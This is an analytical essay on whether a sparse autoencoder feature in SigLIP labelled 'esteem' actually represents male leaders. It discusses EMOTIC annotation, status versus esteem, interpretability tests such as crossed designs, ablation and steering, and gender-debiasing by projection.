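Kosti and colleagues define esteem in EMOTIC as "feelings of favourable opinion or judgement; respect; admiration; gratefulness". This definition is still used, for example in *LongEmo* (2026), which applies EMOTIC's 26 categories to long videos. Each term in the definition describes a feeling towards someone or something. If a patient is grateful to a surgeon, the patient feels esteem and the surgeon is its object.

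The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit make the same distinction in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* (2004). They reduce the relationship to an actor, A, and an observer, B. A does something, B sees it, and B spontaneously forms a favourable attitude (esteem) or an unfavourable one (disesteem). The attitude is B's, although A cares about it and may behave better to earn esteem.

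They had earlier argued, in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (2000), that B can choose to praise A but cannot simply decide to esteem A. They also argued that esteem depends on comparison, so someone who clears litter from the pavement outside their house will win more esteem if nobody else on the street does. Their book *The Economy of Esteem* names performance, publicity and presentation relative to others as influences on how much esteem a person receives.

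Brennan and Pettit argue that a larger audience increases the esteem or disesteem at stake, and a president has one of the largest audiences. But a photograph of a president at a lectern looks much the same whether the public admires or despises him, so a feature that responds to such pictures could reliably indicate publicity but not esteem.

Status is close to esteem, but not identical. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that a person receives from others. People give status to someone who seems able and willing to help them achieve their goals, so an engineer might have high status among colleagues and none in a football team. Both this definition and EMOTIC's definition of esteem include "respect" and "admiration". The sociologist Max Weber defined status as "an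 effective claim to social esteem" (quoted in *What is social status*).

By these definitions, being esteemed is part of having status, so a model that represents status and esteem similarly may have learned something true about them. Neither definition mentions men, so the connection with gender must come from something else, such as the pictures, the labels or the society they record.

Power differs from esteem in that Anderson and colleagues define it as the ability to influence others by controlling resources or punishing people. A supervisor who got his job through nepotism, in their example, has power over his subordinates but not their respect. Power and respect usually go together, as Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2022) also note. In studies that Anderson and colleagues cite, people's ratings of their peers' status correlated at 0.84 with ratings of respect and at 0.80 with ratings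 of leadership. The pictures a model learns from would therefore show many people who have both.

People can also gain rank without being esteemed. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguish prestige, which is freely given deference, from dominance, which relies on force or the threat of it. They propose that people defer to skilled individuals to stay close and learn from them, and that newcomers then use this deference to decide whom to copy. In *Two Ways to the Top* (2013), Cheng, Tracy and colleagues report two studies in which prestige, which produces respect, and dominance, which produces fear, were separate routes to influence.

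"Masculine authority and institutional power" covers both leaders who are esteemed and leaders who are not. A general whose officers obey him only out of fear has authority and power, but EMOTIC treats fear and esteem as separate categories. So a feature for powerful men would be active in many situations where nobody feels esteem.

These invented cases separate feeling esteem, receiving it and holding office:

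| Person in the picture | Feels esteem | Receives esteem | Holds office |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fan gazing at a singer | Yes | No | No |
| The singer, looking at his guitar | No | Yes | No |
| A manager appointed by his uncle | No | No | Yes |
| A popular president thanking a rescue worker | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By EMOTIC's definition, only the fan and the president should have the "esteem" label. A feature for male leaders might be active on the manager and the president. It would match the president's label only because he is a leader who also feels esteem.

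### Whose esteem EMOTIC labels

If EMOTIC's annotators labelled only what the person in the picture seemed to feel, a formal portrait of an admired leader should not have the "esteem" label unless the leader seems to admire someone. EMOTIC's "confidence" category fits such a portrait better because it includes feeling certain and proud.

But annotators saw a looser summary above each task, with instructions to select a category "if it is applicable to the person in the given context". This wording makes no difference for happiness, which applies to the person who feels it. Esteem, however, can seem to apply to the person who receives it, since we speak of holding someone in high esteem. An annotator who saw a president surrounded by a cheering crowd could easily have selected esteem for him.

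Annotators also rated each person's valence, arousal and dominance (how much control the person feels over the situation) from 1 to 10, which gives some indirect evidence of how they used the "esteem" label. The label was more common at high dominance, as we would expect if annotators gave it to people in charge. However, so was "excitement", which has no particular connection with authority, while pain and sadness were at the low end. The pattern could arise simply because people in pleasant situations tend to look in control. Annotators also disagreed more about dominance than about valence, with average standard deviations of 1.84 and 1.04.

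A second clue comes from the models that Kosti and colleagues trained on these labels. Some models used only the image of the person's body, and others also used the whole picture. They scored each model by average precision, which measures how well it ranks people who have a label above people who don't. Models that used the whole picture got the best result for 25 of the 26 categories. The exception was esteem, which scored 19.5% with the body alone and 17.7% with the surroundings added.

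If annotators had mostly chosen "esteem" for people at lecterns or in front of flags, seeing the lecterns and flags should have helped. The lack of improvement is weak evidence against this idea, because the difference is less than two points and a suit or a confident pose is visible without the surroundings.

Newer models have not done much better on esteem. *Robust Emotion Recognition in Context Debiasing* (2024), a paper on stopping emotion models from relying on misleading context, lists ten results for each category, ranging from 12% to 29% for esteem and from 66% to 80% for confidence. Part of the gap may reflect how common each label is, because even random guessing gets a higher average precision on a common label. But we would also expect low scores if some annotators used "esteem" for people who seemed to admire someone and others used it for people who seemed admirable. Another,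 simpler possibility is that admiration is hard to see in a still photograph.

### Where the male leaders could come from

The developer names SigLIP, EMOTIC and Reddit as possible sources of the gender bias, but does not estimate how much each contributes. The three sources enter the analysis at different points, so each could explain a different part of the result.

SigLIP's embeddings must distinguish pictures of male leaders from other pictures, because an autoencoder cannot find a distinction that the embeddings lack. But the feature is weak evidence of what SigLIP associates with the word "esteem". The developer chose the feature by averaging over photographs, and the word came from EMOTIC's annotators, so feature 61207 could have ranked first even if SigLIP had never seen "esteem" in a caption. The similarities between SigLIP's word embeddings in the later post are more relevant to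 that association, but the developer did not use them to choose the feature.

The EMOTIC dataset, in which 66% of the people are male, determines which features rank highly. If annotators had given the "esteem" label to men and women at equal rates, about two-thirds of the people with that label would be men. That would raise the average strength of features for men, as it would for every other label. The developer reports that the top three features for disapproval all show women, so the surplus of men can't be the whole explanation.

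Something must connect men with esteem in particular. Annotators may have been more inclined to see esteem in men, or the photographs may show occasions such as business meetings and award ceremonies where most people were men. EMOTIC records each person's gender, so it would be easy to check whether the share of men among those with the "esteem" label is well above 66%. Telling the two explanations apart would be harder because it requires comparing men and women in similar situations.

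The autoencoder was trained on pictures from Reddit, which influenced the features it learned, and the developer also used Reddit pictures to name those features. EMOTIC's photographs come from internet searches and two public image collections, so few are likely to show world leaders. The feature may have ranked first because it was moderately active on ordinary men in suits, say at a conference. World leaders could then be its strongest examples because Reddit has many clear photographs of them. If so, the "men" part of the description would be relevant to EMOTIC's esteem label, while the "world leaders" part would mainly reflect Reddit's pictures.

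The developer adds a fourth possible cause, which is that sparsity turns loose associations into stronger and more discrete ones. This is plausible, and a small calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose the training set contains 100 pictures of leaders, 90 of men and 10 of women, and the dictionary has separate features for "leader", "man" and "woman". Each picture needs two active features, so the total is 200. Now let the dictionary add one feature that covers a combination:

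| Extra feature | Active features for 90 men | Active features for 10 women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Male leader | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Female leader | 180 | 10 | 190 |

A feature for male leaders would reduce the total number of active features nine times as much as one for female leaders, so training would favour it if the dictionary had room for only one. The "leader" and "woman" features would still represent female leaders. A dictionary can therefore contain a feature for male leaders and none for female leaders, although the underlying model represents both equally well.

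A dictionary of 262,144 features may be large enough to include one for female leaders too. That feature could rank lower for esteem only because fewer of EMOTIC's photographs activate it. The developer suggests something similar in the earlier post, hypothesizing that features unrelated to gender also respond to the emotion but are less prominent. The posts concentrate on the top few features for each label, where a majority group in the photographs would have the most influence.

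### Three accounts of the feature

The developer says the feature mixes concepts. If so, it should respond to esteem itself as well as to male leaders, for instance in a picture of a girl looking admiringly at her grandmother. The descriptions in the two posts don't mention any such response, but they are based on the strongest examples, so the feature could still respond less strongly to admiration.

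Alternatively, the feature may have one meaning, male leaders, and "esteem" may be the wrong label. This fits the published descriptions better, because the CEOs, politicians and sitcom casts they mention are all groups of men, and none of the descriptions is of people who visibly admire someone. "Male leaders" is about as coherent a concept as "military pallbearers", although it would count as a combination on a list that had separate entries for "men" and "leaders".

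This feature ranked first for esteem, but a feature can do that without representing esteem, because a high average only requires it to be active on photographs with that label, for whatever reason. In the later post, the third-ranked feature for esteem shows bridges, and few people would call that an esteem feature.

On the third account, the feature is a legitimate part of a representation spread over many features. The developer also leans towards this account, arguing that an emotion needs many features and that some of them represent "societal constructs". This is reasonable for esteem in particular, because status partly consists in being esteemed, and someone who understood the word but didn't know what kinds of people a society tends to admire would understand esteem incompletely. A feature could also belong to the representation without being exclusive to esteem. In *From Syntax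 to Emotion*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) found that emotion representations in language models include features that several emotions share.

The problem with this account is that it can fit almost any feature. The developer suggests that bridges appear for esteem because people associate them with stability and security, but one could tell a similar story about the guitars and home-built computers that the earlier post lists under the second esteem feature. The condition proposed for the pallbearers would exclude some features. Applied here, it requires that changing the feature's strength alter how well pictures match "esteem" or "admired".

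The feature could be harmful even if it is part of SigLIP's representation of esteem. If SigLIP relied heavily on signs of male leadership to recognise esteem, it would match the word less well with pictures of admired women. That bias in the model would be a more serious problem than a misleading label on a feature.

The second and third accounts are compatible, because a feature can respond only to male leaders and still help SigLIP match pictures with "esteem". The first and second cannot both be true, because they differ on whether the feature responds to esteem when the picture has no male leader. "Male leaders" is the better label on the evidence in the posts, but it is unclear whether the feature affects how SigLIP represents esteem. The developer's attempt to subtract "male" from the feature is relevant to the first account, but the subtraction changes more than gender.

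### A similar label in a language model

Features in language models also have labels of this kind, often written automatically. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing autoencoder features, lists a feature of Llama 3.1 8B under the label "references to dignity and social status". The feature is number 4973 of 32,768 in a dictionary for layer 26, near the end of the model. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the label.

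Like "esteem", the label combines a moral or emotional idea with social rank. Under the logit lens, the vocabulary entries that the feature's decoder direction promotes most include "folk", "landers", "arians" and "ocrats", and the top entry is 们, a Chinese suffix that makes words for people plural. These are mostly words and endings for groups of people, as in "islanders", "vegetarians" and "aristocrats". Only "ocrats" has an obvious connection with status, and none has much to do with dignity.

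The label could still correctly describe what activates the feature. For example, the feature might activate on "noble" or "common" in a sentence about social classes, and then make "folk" more likely as the next word.

Checking this requires reading the text on which the feature is active, but Neuronpedia displays no activating examples for it. It lists the feature as active on 0.404% of tokens, which would be about 12,700 tokens if that figure comes from the 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens that it also lists. For now, "groups of people" fits the visible evidence better than "dignity and social status".

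## How a feature gets the wrong label, and tests that separate mixed concepts

The labels "esteem" and "dignity and social status" probably went wrong in different ways. The developer chose feature 61207 because it was active on photographs that annotators had labelled "esteem". The Neuronpedia label came from a language model, which normally writes a label by summarising the examples that activate the feature most strongly. Either method can produce a label that sounds right but fits only part of what the feature does.

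### Choosing a feature because it correlates with a label

Suppose that in a photo collection, every admired person wears a suit and nobody else does. Two models represent each photo with the same two-number activation, in which the first number measures admiration and the second measures suits. The two numbers are equal for every photo, as in (2, 2) or (0, 0). Model A uses the first number as its score for "esteem", and model B uses the second. The two models agree on the score of every photo, so any correlation we compute will be the same for both. But if we steer by adding (1, 0) to the activation, the score rises by 1 in model A and doesn't change in model B.

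Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* If steering or ablation moves an activation in a direction along which activations never varied across the observed inputs, the model's behaviour on those inputs does not determine how it will respond.

In one example of the problem, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method for finding important features ranked one feature first and another 23rd. Ablating the top feature altered the activation four times as much as ablating the 23rd, but hardly changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely.

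Guo and colleagues picked this example after their main analysis, in which they predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the answer's score in four model-autoencoder pairs. A linear probe, which relies on correlation, predicted the direction correctly in 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation, were correct in 91% to 97%. The probe used only the last token, so it predicted no change for features that were active only on earlier tokens. This probably explains part of its low accuracy.

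A high average on EMOTIC's esteem photographs is therefore a good reason to test feature 61207, but it isn't enough to determine the feature's label.

### Reading only the strongest examples

An older study shows how misleading a neuron's strongest examples can be. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For a sample of neurons in the last layer, they read the ten sentences from a collection that activated each neuron most strongly.

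Neuron 221 seemed to respond to the meanings of songs when tested on questions from Quora. In a set of Wikipedia sentences, its strongest examples described events introduced by a date, such as a battle or a new record contract. In novels, they described characters taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who had only one of these collections could easily have been confident in a label that failed on the others.

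Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They didn't know whether a set was a random sample or held the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or a random direction. Both found a pattern in 14% of the random samples, 80% of the sets for neurons, and 82% of the sets for random directions, although there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent anything. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of sentences.

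Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ones furthest along any direction are likely to be near one another and therefore similar. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the same direction picks out a different group of similar sentences in each. The researchers recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

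Sparse autoencoder features should be less prone to this illusion because they are inactive on most inputs. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that baselines with random or constrained features were competitive with a fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder on four standard measures. A useful check is therefore to measure how often a random feature's strongest examples also look coherent.

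The developer ranked feature 61207 using EMOTIC photographs but described it from Reddit pictures. Checking which images activate it most strongly in EMOTIC, in a news archive and in a collection of family albums would show whether the label "male leaders" fits outside Reddit.

### Two concepts that occur together

More datasets don't help separate two concepts that occur together in all of them. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that sparsity favours the simpler concept in such cases. The argument concerns reasoning and words such as "wait", but applies equally to mourning and coffins.

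Suppose every picture of mourning shows a coffin, which adds 1 to the activation along one direction. The mourners' behaviour is more varied and adds 0.2 along each of 25 other directions. The two contributions are equally long, because 25 × 0.2² = 1. Let the dictionary have a feature for each of the 26 directions, all at right angles. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.5, the best strength for each feature is the activation along its direction minus λ/2, or zero if the result is negative:

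coffin: 1 − 0.25 = 0.75

each aspect of behaviour: 0.2 − 0.25 < 0, so 0

The autoencoder keeps most of the coffin signal and loses all of the behaviour signal. Someone searching for features that are more active on pictures of mourning than on other pictures would find the coffin feature and might label it "mourning". This calculation assumes an ideal dictionary and leaves out how training works, so it only shows that this mislabelling is possible.

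Ma and colleagues looked for the error in language models. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. This increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, counting increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large increase of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

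For 248 features that passed this test, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, proposed an explanation of what activated each feature and generated possible counterexamples to the "reasoning" label. Some were texts without reasoning, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, meant to activate the feature to more than half its maximum. Others were paraphrases of the feature's strongest reasoning examples, meant to bring the activation below a twentieth of the maximum. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

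This test is severe because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions. Applying it to a well-understood feature, such as the one for Arabic script, would show how often a correct label passes. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread over many features, in which case we shouldn't expect any single feature to pass. An emotion could also be spread over many features.

### A label broader than its evidence

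Labels are often too broad because the test inputs are too easy. Suppose a feature responds only to male politicians, and its label is "politicians". A random sample of 1,000 pictures might include 10 male politicians and 2 female ones. A judge who used the label to predict whether the feature was active would be wrong only about the 2 female politicians, so the accuracy would be 99.8%. On a sample of 50 male and 50 female politicians, the accuracy would be 50%.

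In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore test labels on sentences that closely resemble a feature's real examples but do not activate it. They also divide each explanation into components and revise it repeatedly. For feature 61207, the components might be "man", "holds office" and "formal setting", and each could be wrong independently of the others.

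The research group EleutherAI finds difficult counterexamples by looking for features with similar decoder directions. Because of feature splitting, the inputs that activate a neighbouring feature are often close to the original concept but outside it. The neighbours of feature 61207 might respond to female leaders, male actors or men at business conferences. Testing the label on pictures that activate these neighbours would be much more informative than testing it on pictures of cats and beaches.

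### A boredom feature that produced sadness

Presa and de Oliveira, who steered language models to write emotional scenes, corrected two of their labels. The first was for feature 101277 in Llama, which they had listed as "boredom". When they used it to steer seven scenes, their panel of language-model judges classified five as sadness. The logit lens helped explain this result by showing that the feature promoted words such as "tired", "defeat", "bleak" and "depressing". Boredom and melancholy both involve a loss of interest, so the original label was partly right. The replacement, feature 39496, promotes "boring" and "bored" and produced boredom in all three test scenes.

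The other feature, number 57497, was the top candidate for confusion because it was distinctively active on scenes about confused people. Steering with it at four strengths and with three kinds of prompt produced no scenes that the judges called confused. Presa and de Oliveira first concluded that Llama's training had blocked confusion. The logit lens then showed that the feature promoted "street", "city" and "sidewalk", and the steered scenes were about being lost in a city. There were only five test scenes for each emotion, so one or two set in unfamiliar streets could have been enough to make the search pick this feature for confusion.

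In this case, steering showed that the label was wrong but suggested a false explanation, which the logit lens corrected. A search of the whole dictionary found a better candidate, feature 88159, which promotes "clarify" and "misconception". Steering with it produced confusion in all three scenes. This result needs a control, because the judges also tended to call incoherent text "confused", and this one required the highest steering strength of the 12 features in its catalogue. Steering with a random feature at the same strength would show how much of the apparent confusion came from incoherent text.

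The logit lens alone can also give a feature the wrong label. One feature promoted "comedy" and "comedian", and a language model gave these words 10 out of 10 for purity. But steering with the feature tended to produce embarrassment, perhaps because much comedy is about embarrassing situations.

### A crossed test for esteem and status

To find out whether feature 61207 responds to esteem or status, we need pictures in which the two vary independently. Esteem means that someone visibly admires or thanks the central person, and status means that the central person holds an office. Gender and photographic style also need to vary, because many of the pictures that activate the feature most strongly are press photographs of men. Four factors with two values each give 16 groups of pictures.

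These are invented average strengths for a feature in each group:

| | Man, press photo | Man, snapshot | Woman, press photo | Woman, snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esteem and rank (evacuees thank a general) | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Rank only (a minister eats alone) | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Esteem only (neighbours thank a rescuer) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither (someone waits for a bus) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

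The effect of a factor is the average of the eight groups that have it minus the average of the eight that don't:

rank: 40/8 − 10/8 = 3.75

man rather than woman: 36/8 − 14/8 = 2.75

press photo rather than snapshot: 33/8 − 17/8 = 2.00

esteem: 28/8 − 22/8 = 0.75

If we compared only admired male leaders in press photos with unadmired women in snapshots, we would find a difference of 9 and might attribute all of it to esteem. In the crossed design, esteem accounts for only 0.75.

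The effect of rank also depends on gender. Rank raises the average strength by 6 among men (from 1.5 to 7.5) but by only 1.5 among women (from 1 to 2.5). This suggests that "male leaders" describes the feature better than "men" and "leaders" separately.

If feature 61207 mixed esteem with authority, as the developer believes, the third row might instead be 5, 4, 5 and 4, with the other rows unchanged. Esteem and rank would then have the same effect, 2.25, and the feature would activate as strongly when neighbours thank a woman for a rescue as when they thank a man.

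The number of pictures needed depends on how much the feature's activation varies within each group. With 25 pictures per group and a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of each effect is 3 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.3. The effect of 0.75 in the first table would then be statistically detectable but still much smaller than the effect of rank. Because sparse features are often at zero, comparing how often the feature is active in each group is also useful.

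Image generators could help produce pictures that differ in only one factor. *BioPro* (2025) does this for gender, with 5,000 images for each gender that are otherwise similar. But a generator may have its own associations, and might make female generals look less formal or less admired. People who haven't seen the activations should therefore rate every picture for esteem and rank before anyone measures the feature.

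A second set of pictures should show the central person as the admirer, because EMOTIC defines esteem as something a person feels. If the feature is active on neither set, SigLIP's embeddings may not represent visible admiration at all. Training a probe on the whole embedding would test this. Recording the encoder's value for the feature before the TopK rule would also help, because the rule can set a feature to zero when other features in the picture are stronger.

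### What sampling, ablation and steering can add

The crossed test uses pictures chosen by researchers, so we also need to know what activates the feature in an ordinary collection of pictures. If the feature is active on 10,000 pictures, the strongest 16 are 0.16% of them. A better sample would include 50 pictures from each tenth of the active pictures, ranked by activation strength, and several hundred on which the feature is inactive. Zhang and Wang's DAME similarly compares weak, medium and strong examples.

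Such a sample might show that the tenth of pictures that activate the feature most strongly are of male leaders, while most of the other pictures that activate it are of other men in suits. "Formally dressed men" would then be a better label. Pictures that don't activate the feature can reveal male leaders that it misses. But sampling can't separate concepts that nearly always occur together in the collection, or show whether the model uses the feature.

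Ablation tests whether the feature's contribution matters on a particular input. The researcher should subtract only that contribution and leave the rest of the embedding unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder can't reconstruct. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared features that promoted a coherent set of words with control features that were active at the same position and had decoder directions of matching length. Ablating the word-promoting feature affected the associated word's score more in 88% to 100% of pairs. They note that ablation tests what a feature writes and can't validate a claim about what its encoder recognises.

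For feature 61207, ablation is unusually simple. The autoencoder works on SigLIP's final embedding, which SigLIP then compares directly with the embedding of a text. If the feature has strength f and decoder direction d, and t is the text embedding, ablation changes their dot product by

−f × (d · t)

We can approximately predict how ablating a feature will change SigLIP's matching scores by computing d · t, where d is the feature's direction and t is the text embedding of a word such as "esteem", "admired", "leader" or "man". The prediction is approximate because SigLIP divides by the length of the picture embedding, which ablation changes slightly. If d · t is high for "leader" and near zero for "esteem", the feature contributes little to matching pictures with "esteem", however often it is active on EMOTIC's esteem photographs. Steering gives nearly the same information as ablation here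 because both move the embedding along the same line. In a language model, later layers process the change, so steering and ablation can give very different results.

Steering can exaggerate a feature's ordinary role, and it can also change behaviour through a superficial cue. Ma and colleagues point out that amplifying a feature for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often without making it reconsider anything.

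Testing many features also produces many false positives. If none of the 262,144 features in the developer's dictionary affected the match with "esteem", a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 13,100 of them. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera proposes a series of paired ablation tests that limits the share of flagged features that are false positives, even if the researcher stops testing early.

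### Subtracting a direction and projecting it out

The developer tried to separate esteem from gender with arithmetic instead of new pictures. If v is the direction for esteem and g the direction for gender, there are two common ways to do this. Subtraction removes the whole of g:

v′ = v − g

Projection removes only as much of g as v contains:

v′ = v − ((v · g) / (g · g)) g

After projection, v′ is at right angles to g, so moving along g no longer changes the esteem score. Subtracting g does this only if v contains exactly one unit of g.

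Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for gender (1 for a man, −1 for a woman) and the second for esteem. The esteem direction is v = (0.6, 0.8) and the gender direction is g = (1, 0). An admired man has the activation (1, 1), and an admired woman has (−1, 1).

| | Direction | Score for the man | Score for the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| After subtraction | (−0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 1.2 |
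| After projection | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Subtracting g overshoots because v contains only 0.6 of g, so taking away a whole g reverses the bias. Projection gives the man and the woman the same score. Subtracting 0.6g would too, but we would first have to measure the overlap, which the projection formula does.

### Esteem minus male plus adult

In *Emotion Bias in Vision-Language Models*, the developer used subtraction:

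debiased esteem = esteem − male + adult

The "male" and "adult" directions came from EMOTIC's labels for gender and age. The developer describes the result as "slightly more neutral". The "male" direction represented the presence of a person as well as masculinity, so subtracting it also removed people, and the developer says the result was mostly nonsense without "adult". Adding "adult" restored people but also brought in whatever emotions the model associates with adults.

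An invented example with three numbers shows how this can happen:

| Direction | Person | Masculinity | Esteem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esteem | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Male | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Adult | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Esteem − male | −1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Esteem − male + adult | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

After the subtraction, the direction favours pictures without people. Adding "adult" corrects this but restores some of the masculinity, as we might expect, since 66% of the people in EMOTIC are male. The final direction is half as masculine as the original, so it would look "slightly more neutral".

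Subtracting the average for women from the average for men would give a better gender direction, because both averages include the presence of a person, which mostly cancels out. If "female" were (2, −0.5, 0) in the example, "male" minus "female" would be (0, 1, 0), and projecting it out would leave (1, 0, 0.8). This method assumes that gender varies along a single line, and the developer objects that masculinity and femininity are not opposites. EMOTIC's men and women may also appear in different settings, so the difference could include features of sport or offices unless the pictures match in other respects.

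Even removing gender perfectly wouldn't separate esteem from status. If feature 61207 represents male leaders, removing "male" could leave a direction that represents leaders. Testing the new direction on the pictures from the crossed test could show whether it still responds more to rank than to esteem.

### Published results on removing gender

The developer points to projection as an alternative and cites Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*. They tried to remove gender from CLIP's embeddings of celebrity photographs while keeping other information, such as hair colour. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features, selected the features most related to gender, and tried several ways of removing gender.

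One selection method, Stylist, picks the features whose values are distributed most differently for men and women. The table shows its results. Gender imbalance measures how far the mix of men and women in the retrieved pictures is from the mix in the dataset, so 0 is best. Accuracy measures how well the model identifies hair colour in the group where it does worst, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

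| Method | Gender imbalance | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Set the features to zero | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Project out a direction from the decoder | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Project out a direction from the encoder | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| The encoder method with blended weights | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Setting the gender features to zero roughly halved the gender imbalance but left the model little better than guessing at hair colour in the group where it performed worst. Part of this drop in accuracy may come from replacing each embedding with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which also loses other information. Projection from the encoder removed more of the imbalance and reduced accuracy less. Blending the encoder weights before projecting preserved nearly all the accuracy but left more of the imbalance.

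The choice of features mattered at least as much as the method of removal. When Bărbălau and colleagues selected features with a linear probe and set them to zero, the imbalance rose to 0.260, more than twice the level without removal. The result varied widely (±0.154), but it is another reason not to choose features only because they predict a label.

Separating mixed concepts may require several directions. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that bias in models of images and text was spread over a few linear subspaces rather than confined to a few coordinates of the embedding. Its method removed the whole subspace and added back a neutral average to preserve other content, much as the developer's "+ adult" did. This improved on the best earlier method by an average of 18.5% across four measures of fairness.

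In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited Spurious Correlation Removal, a common test of how well ablating features removes an unwanted association from a language model. At its standard settings, the test failed several reliability checks, and Chanin recommends against using it to evaluate autoencoders. Bussmann and colleagues used this kind of test when they found that nested dictionaries separated gender from profession better, so their result needs confirming by another method.
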